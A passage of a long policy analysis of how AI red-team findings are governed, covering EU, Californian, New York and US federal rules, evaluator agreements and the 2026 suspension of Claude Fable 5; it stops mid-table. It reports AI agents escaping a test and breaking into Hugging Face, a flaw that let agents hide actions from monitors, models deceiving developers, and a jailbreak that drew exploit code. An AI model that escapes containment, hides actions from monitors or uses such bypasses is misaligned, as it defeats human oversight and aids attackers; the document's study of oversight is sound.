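As of early December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, although the press has called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. They said the Act has exemptions for research, but the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

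Red teams do much of their work before release, so this dispute affects them. If the lawyers are right, a developer could learn from a test that its model escapes containment and have no enforceable duty to act until it puts the model on the market. The Code goes further, since its signatories promise to assess and reduce risk throughout development. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission would need to base a fine on the Act.

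Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit alone. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU faces political pressure both for and against enforcement. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, while Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

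### California makes developers keep their promises

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses. The state does not choose or approve those thresholds.

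The company must then follow what it wrote. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This is the law's most important effect on red-team findings. Before SB 53, a company that promised safeguards at a certain capability level and then released the model without them mainly risked embarrassment, but now the state's attorney general can take it to court.

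With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report must include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", and the steps the company took under its framework. A company that hired no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The invented company would compare its three dangerous answers with its own threshold and publish the result of its assessment. If its framework allowed release, SB 53 would not prevent it.

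The law also does not stop a company from weakening its framework, but the company must publish any change within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic could therefore still drop a promise to pause development, as it did in February 2026, as long as it explained why. The public could object, but the company would not need outside approval.

A penalty for broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. An attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. A company that committed to a maximum bypass rate of 0.5 per cent would risk a penalty if it released a model after its testers measured 2 per cent. Precise thresholds are easier to enforce under SB 53 than vague ones, but the law does little to make companies set them.

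Amendments also softened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. They also removed risk assessments of models in internal use from public disclosure. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about 15 times as much.

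### Protection for people who report a problem

SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the law, whether they report it inside the company, to the attorney general or to federal regulators. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes these employees as the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

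The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection. This affects red teaming because external testers usually work under contract. Suppose an outside biologist finds that a model gives dangerous help and believes the company has hidden the result. If the biologist goes to the authorities and the company ends the contract, SB 53 would not protect the biologist, though it might protect an employee in the same position.

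The EU has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people "working with" providers, which seems broad enough to include contractors. The tool does not by itself protect anyone from losing work. The Code lists the absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but leaves any binding protection to the EU's separate whistleblower directive.

### New York removes a ban

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and say how far third parties were involved. The revenue and computation thresholds are the same as California's. The framework must describe the company's measures "in detail", whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded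 by the developers, will oversee the law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law. Legislators resisted, and in the compromise they kept faster incident reporting and won the new office, but gave up the ban and accepted fines a tenth as large. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature make these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the resulting law.

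The ban would have taken the final decision away from developers. If a red team had found a grave danger and the developer had released the model anyway, the state could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. The bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable, so judges would have had to decide case by case, much as British courts did with "reasonably practicable" in mining.

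A fair objection to such a rule is that a developer deciding on a release could not have known which risks a court would find unreasonable. British judges could compare one mine with others and draw on long experience of roof falls, but the first court to hear an AI case would have had almost nothing to compare it with. The ban was also narrower than it may sound. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the New York bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it. Legislators could have dealt with the uncertainty and kept the duty by defining "unreasonable" more closely or telling the new office to do so. As the law stands, a developer that knows from its own tests that a model is dangerous can release it in New York if its framework permits and it publishes the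 required documents. People who are later harmed might still sue under ordinary liability law, but the RAISE Act gives them no new right to do so.

### Findings and incidents

The reporting deadlines in all three laws apply to incidents, and a red-team finding is usually not an incident. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California allows 15 days but requires an immediate report of imminent physical danger. In the EU, the time limit for signatories of the Code depends on the harm.

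| Event linked to a model | Deadline for the first report under the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this increases catastrophic risk, but only "outside of an evaluation context". A company therefore need not report such deception if a red team catches it in a test. There is good reason for this exception, because red teams provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report every case they found within 72 hours might test less. But it is hard to tell whether the exception applies when a model breaks out of a test, as in the Hugging Face case. New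 York's other categories require death, injury or damage on a very large scale, so a similar break-in that hurt nobody might not be reportable there. Under the EU Code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

Outsiders will see little of what companies report. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters, incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined data. The summary will show how many incidents there were, but probably not which developer had them or whether its red team had warned of the problem.

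### Outside verification and audits

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Newer state laws address this gap. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from 2026, cover organisations that verify AI systems and the auditors who examine them. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028.

An audit can be useful even where companies set their own thresholds. Under SB 53, the attorney general is likely to learn of a broken promise only from the company's publications, an incident or a whistleblower. An auditor with access to internal records could compare what the red team found with what the company published, and check whether anyone retested any fixes.

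But an auditor who checks compliance with a weak framework can only confirm that the company complied with it. Suppose a company's framework allows up to 5 per cent of malicious actors to get past its safeguards, and an auditor finds that the true share is 4 per cent. The company would pass the audit, even though that share is eight times the 0.5 per cent allowed by the regulator's risk limit in the earlier invented example.

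The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department announced a task force for this in January. Legal commentators have suggested that the task force could argue that the RAISE Act compels speech or burdens trade between states.

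### The federal government turns to voluntary schemes

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report their red-team results to the federal government. The order did not define which results would be unacceptable. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before public release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks. The scheme could have produced thresholds that developers did not write. But in August, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the updated testing framework.

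Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects that nobody outside the testing process will know which companies it covers, what criteria the evaluators use, or who the "trusted partners" with early access are. He argues that testing is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which it cannot do in secret. People may suspect favouritism if a model passes, or a political motive if the government restricts one, as it did when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. He also asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim and still gets the government's approval would remain liable for the damage.

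Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified because attackers could use them, but he rightly distinguishes those details from the criteria. The government can keep its test questions secret, which also stops developers from training models on them, and still publish the level of performance that would make a model too dangerous. If it keeps that threshold secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials set it in advance or adjusted it after seeing the result. They also cannot tell whether it is stricter than a company's own threshold.

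On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promise four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons
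- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The last of these makes identifiable people responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, which many red-team exercises have lacked. But under the text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor has to check only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could find that a filter works as designed and have no reason to ask whether it lets too many attacks through.

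According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, a company that does nothing faces no penalty. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring says the force will deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

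### Do any of these rules state a tolerable level of risk?

| Regime | Who sets the threshold | Who judges a finding | What the developer must do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer; the Commission can overrule it | Under the Code, make the risk acceptable before proceeding, and report to the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible restriction or recall |
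| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Follow its own framework and publish its assessments | Up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with a state office overseeing compliance | Follow its own framework and publish its assessments | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal testing scheme, 2026 | Unknown, because the criteria are secret | Government evaluators and possibly partners | Nothing that the public can check | None published; the scheme is voluntary |
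| White House accord | The companies | The company, its auditor and a board committee | Fix the problems it identifies | None |

California and New York let developers write their own thresholds and require only that they follow them. Developers in the EU also write their own risk tiers, but the Code specifies four dangers they must cover and requires a safety margin, and the Commission can reject their conclusion.

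None of these published rules sets a tolerable level of risk. Their limits of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue only determine which models or companies they cover. California and New York come closest with their definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but doesn't specify a probability. A company could conclude that its model has a one in 100 chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, or one in a million, and neither figure would in itself break the law. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, specify what probability of death is tolerable.

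Lawmakers had some reason to leave such probabilities out, because they are hard to estimate. But SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, so a legislature could also ask for the estimated probability and the assumptions behind it before trying to set a maximum.

The AI Act also bans some practices outright, such as using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and a developer cannot escape these bans by writing a lenient framework. The bans work because officials can recognise the practices. A model's help with a biological weapon is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is too much. The European Commission would have to make that decision the first time it ordered a company to withdraw a model because of systemic risk. If it published its reasons, other developers could compare their red-team findings with a regulator's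 decision rather than a developer's framework.

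## Who judges whether a discovered risk is acceptable?

The developer usually decides whether a discovered risk is acceptable, and outside evaluators at most advise it. Governments rarely intervene, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, because of one red-team finding, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The government did not publish its reasons at the time.

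### Who decides inside a developer

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives three groups a part in the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, uses the test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees the process and can require further safeguards or stop a release.

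Formally, the committee is fairly independent. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the nonprofit that oversees the company. In safety decisions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for delays to two models and that its requests for more data had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that nobody outside knows what prompted the delays.

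The coalition is more critical of the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

A committee can also judge only the risks that someone brings to it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". About two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff had in effect decided the risk was acceptable, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

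OpenAI's legal commitments do not fully protect this structure either. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Because this is the document SB 53 enforces, OpenAI could probably bypass the group without risking a penalty.

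The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. That gives them influence over who runs the company, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

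In both companies, the people who advise on a release work for the business that profits from it. This conflict of interest can affect their judgement long before the final meeting, for example when staff choose which tests to run or how to describe an ambiguous result. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and accused it of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whether or not that accusation is true, the conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to want a second opinion.

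### What an outside evaluator can contribute

An outside organisation can test a model to produce new evidence, review the developer's reasoning about existing evidence, or hold a veto over the release. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, finds it odd that people so often treat testing and reviewing as a single activity. The two require different skills, and a team that is good at breaking into a company's computers has no particular advantage in judging whether the company's overall argument is sound. He also expects most of the facts in a risk assessment to come from the developer.

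Outsiders still produce a minority of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. It identifies the organisations behind 519 evaluations and finds that 68 per cent were internal. That leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card, with the same few outside groups appearing repeatedly. The count includes only evaluations that developers disclosed and gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a month of expert red teaming, so it is a better guide to who takes part than to how much influence they have. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it conducts under its own framework.

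A review by METR (2026) shows that checking a developer's reasoning can reveal gaps in it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR, which also saw unpublished material, thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research considerably before it could fully automate it.

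On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR published this verdict on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model.

If METR had held a veto in February and judged only the report, it would presumably have delayed a model that it now considers safe in this respect. Without a veto, it could only explain afterwards that Anthropic had reached the right answer with an inadequate argument. That explanation can help Anthropic improve its next report, and METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers. But the explanation would not have protected anyone if Anthropic's answer had been wrong.

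GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed a narrower kind of review, called a third-party compliance review, which checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. For example, a reviewer with access to OpenAI's internal records could determine whether the company followed its own rule on halting development when GPT-6 Astra became Critical. The reviewer would not assess whether the framework was strict enough, and would have little to check if the developer's promises were vague.

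None of the evaluation agreements that developers have announced gives the evaluator a veto over releases, and there are good reasons to hesitate before adding one. Most evaluators are small nonprofits that answer to their funders and boards, not to the public. If developers could choose who held the veto, they would have a reason to pick someone lenient. A public authority is better suited to hold it because courts and legislators can correct that authority, though it needs evaluators to supply the evidence.

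### Who pays and who can publish

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that developers fund some of the outside groups that help evaluate their models. The rest of the money comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore depend heavily on one or two foundations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), says evaluators still need a viable business model.

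Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and will pay it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

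Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, and NPR describes the relationship as lopsided. A reader of Shlegeris's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron, a client it did not want to lose. Shlegeris shares the concern, though he says Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers. An evaluator with no other source of access might not survive without them.

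He also says that developers that disclose little are hard to score. If an assessor assumes the worst, the developer can tell its staff that the assessor is uninformed. For example, the group AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because Google had published little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. If the assessor makes its best guess instead, a developer with something to hide benefits from hiding it. An assessor could avoid part of this problem by publishing both its best guess and the worst case the evidence allows.

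Another problem arises when an evaluator sees private evidence but can publish only the conclusion. Readers cannot check the reasoning themselves and have to trust the evaluator, which makes its independence much more important.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

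Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of its three levels of access need its approval to publish.

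OpenAI's four agreements of November are narrower. Their terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, differ a good deal from one evaluator to another.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
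| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | General lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

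METR will also study one large training run at OpenAI. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not how serious the gap is.

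Mowshowitz points out that none of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. GovAI proposed compliance reviews for this purpose. OpenAI has invited outsiders to look for dangers in its models without asking them to judge its decisions.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI suggests that embedded work can find serious problems. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and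 the researchers could not disclose where it had done so. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot improved OpenAI's safeguards, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's assurance that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

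### The government acts on Claude Fable 5

The agreements with evaluators leave the release decision with the developer. For Claude Fable 5, the government took that decision away for 18 days.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said at launch that narrower ones were probably unavoidable.

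Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that the safeguards had a weakness. Amazon's researchers had found a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that a person familiar with the discussions told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

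On Friday 12 June, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The two sides later gave conflicting accounts of the day. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position, who said the company got 90 minutes to remove the model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official, who called the order "a last resort" after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them.

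Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

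### The reasons the government gave

The public knows the government's reasons mainly through unnamed officials. These officials feared that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards in ways that threatened national security, and they doubted Anthropic's assurances that the model was safe. Lardinois's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after U.S. export control order* reports that the White House also complained that the company had put its consumer model ahead of safety. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* mentions a broader worry in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

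The most serious claim came from the news site Semafor, which reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass. Financial Express added that it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that officials never raised Chinese access in their talks and that it blocks its products in China. Nobody outside the government can assess the suspicion, but if it was correct, officials had a much stronger case for moving quickly because a hostile group already had the method.

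The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the national security concern, and on the day of the order the company had received only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department still had not explained the controls when they ended, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The public therefore had no official account of how severe the government thought the bypass was, which threshold Fable 5 had crossed, or what Anthropic had to prove before restoring access.

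### Anthropic's defence and the new classifier

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company tested at least eight models on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

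If Anthropic's tests were sound, this is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have done. A task that weaker models can also do doesn't show how much more a stronger model can do. To settle the matter, testers would have had to try the bypass on tasks that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no such abilities, but its post does not describe how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

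Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its statement on the day of the order described a demonstration that identified a few minor vulnerabilities, and only its longer account on 30 June mentioned exploit code. The difference may be unimportant, since weaker models could write the same code, but it suggests that even Anthropic did not have all the facts when officials had to decide.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects dangerous requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through in the rest isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

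That figure covers only one known technique, and it is unclear how much danger the fix removed. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may still get similar help. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the new classifier did little to reduce the risk. The government also had reason to examine Opus 4.8 if it was right that the danger was serious.

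Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary, not a published CAISI report. If it is accurate, the government's technical experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick did not say what level of safety the approval was based on.

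### What the two sides had no agreement on

No agreed scale existed for the severity of a jailbreak. In computer security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of software flaws, which helps companies decide what to fix first. Without an equivalent for jailbreaks, Anthropic could call the bypass minor while officials could call it a threat to national security. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

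Such a scale would need to account for how cautious the safeguards are. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. A bypass that only gets those harmless requests answered defeats the filter without giving access to anything dangerous. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were of this kind. If officials treat every bypass as equally serious, they penalise developers for being cautious. If a developer had allowed routine requests to find vulnerabilities, Amazon would have had no bypass to report, even though the model would have given the same help.

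The two sides also lacked a common baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models already available and found close to zero uplift. Officials may have compared the model's behaviour with what Anthropic had promised its safeguards would block, and by that standard the bypass was a clear failure. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures added risk and the second measures whether the safeguards worked as promised. Raman and colleagues' warning about using current models as the baseline is less relevant here, since even a model as small as Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit, but it would apply if the only models to match Fable 5 had been a few weeks old.

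Finally, there was no agreed procedure for handling the finding. Amazon's concerns went to the White House, and within about a day Anthropic faced an ultimatum. There were no rules for when Anthropic should see the evidence in writing, who would test the claim about weaker models, how long a suspension could last, or who could hear an appeal. The EU's AI Act settles at least some of the procedure. It requires substantiated concern before the Commission acts and lets the Commission accept binding commitments.

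### Was the order arbitrary?

Anthropic's strongest complaint is about consistency. It said that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, leading developers would have to stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was a more serious finding, yet OpenAI released that model after saying it had fixed the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because UK AISI found the jailbreak before the launch. Still, the government never said what made Fable 5 different, so other developers could not tell which findings could lead to a recall of their own models.

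The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, but the order as written would have left American users with full access. They lost it only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The weaker models that could reproduce Amazon's examples stayed on sale. Zafar notes that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so some people were bound to wonder whether the order had more to do with that dispute than with the bypass. Publishing the reasons for the order would have been the best way to address that suspicion.

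On the other hand, officials had to decide before they could know how far the bypass went. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had a report that the safeguards keeping that ability from the public had failed within days of launch. The reassurance came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a suspension, while Amazon, as a major investor, had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

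Acting on weak evidence can be right when the possible damage is large. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials had seen a 2 per cent chance that someone could extend the bypass to the model's full hacking abilities, and had expected $10 billion of damage if that happened. The expected loss would be $200 million, so a suspension costing less than that would be worthwhile, even with a 98 per cent chance that the bypass would turn out to be harmless. A rule that required proof of serious danger before any action would forbid that suspension.

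But the result depends on the 2 per cent figure, which new evidence can quickly change. If a few days of testing had reduced it to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would have fallen to $10 million, and the suspension might have cost more than it saved. Uncertainty can therefore justify an emergency stop, but not necessarily one lasting 18 days. The longer the suspension lasts, the more officials should be expected to have tested the bypass and to explain what they found.

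The order was defensible as a stop of a few days if officials believed what they told reporters. But it was an arbitrary way to judge acceptable risk, because nobody could predict it from a published standard or check it against one afterwards. Anthropic's own statement says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. A law could meet both the officials' and Anthropic's concerns by allowing an immediate suspension on limited evidence, provided that the developer receives the evidence in writing and the suspension lapses within a week or two unless the authority publishes its reasons for continuing.

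The same uncertainty soon affected OpenAI, which delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Because this was only a request, there was no order for anyone to challenge. According to CNA, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

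## Do developers act on what red teams find?

Orders like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 are very rare. Normally the developer alone decides how to respond to a finding, and no public register records the decision. Anyone who wants to know how often developers act has to read evaluators' published findings and then look for the companies' responses.

Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down in stages.

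| Group | Findings | What put a finding in the group |
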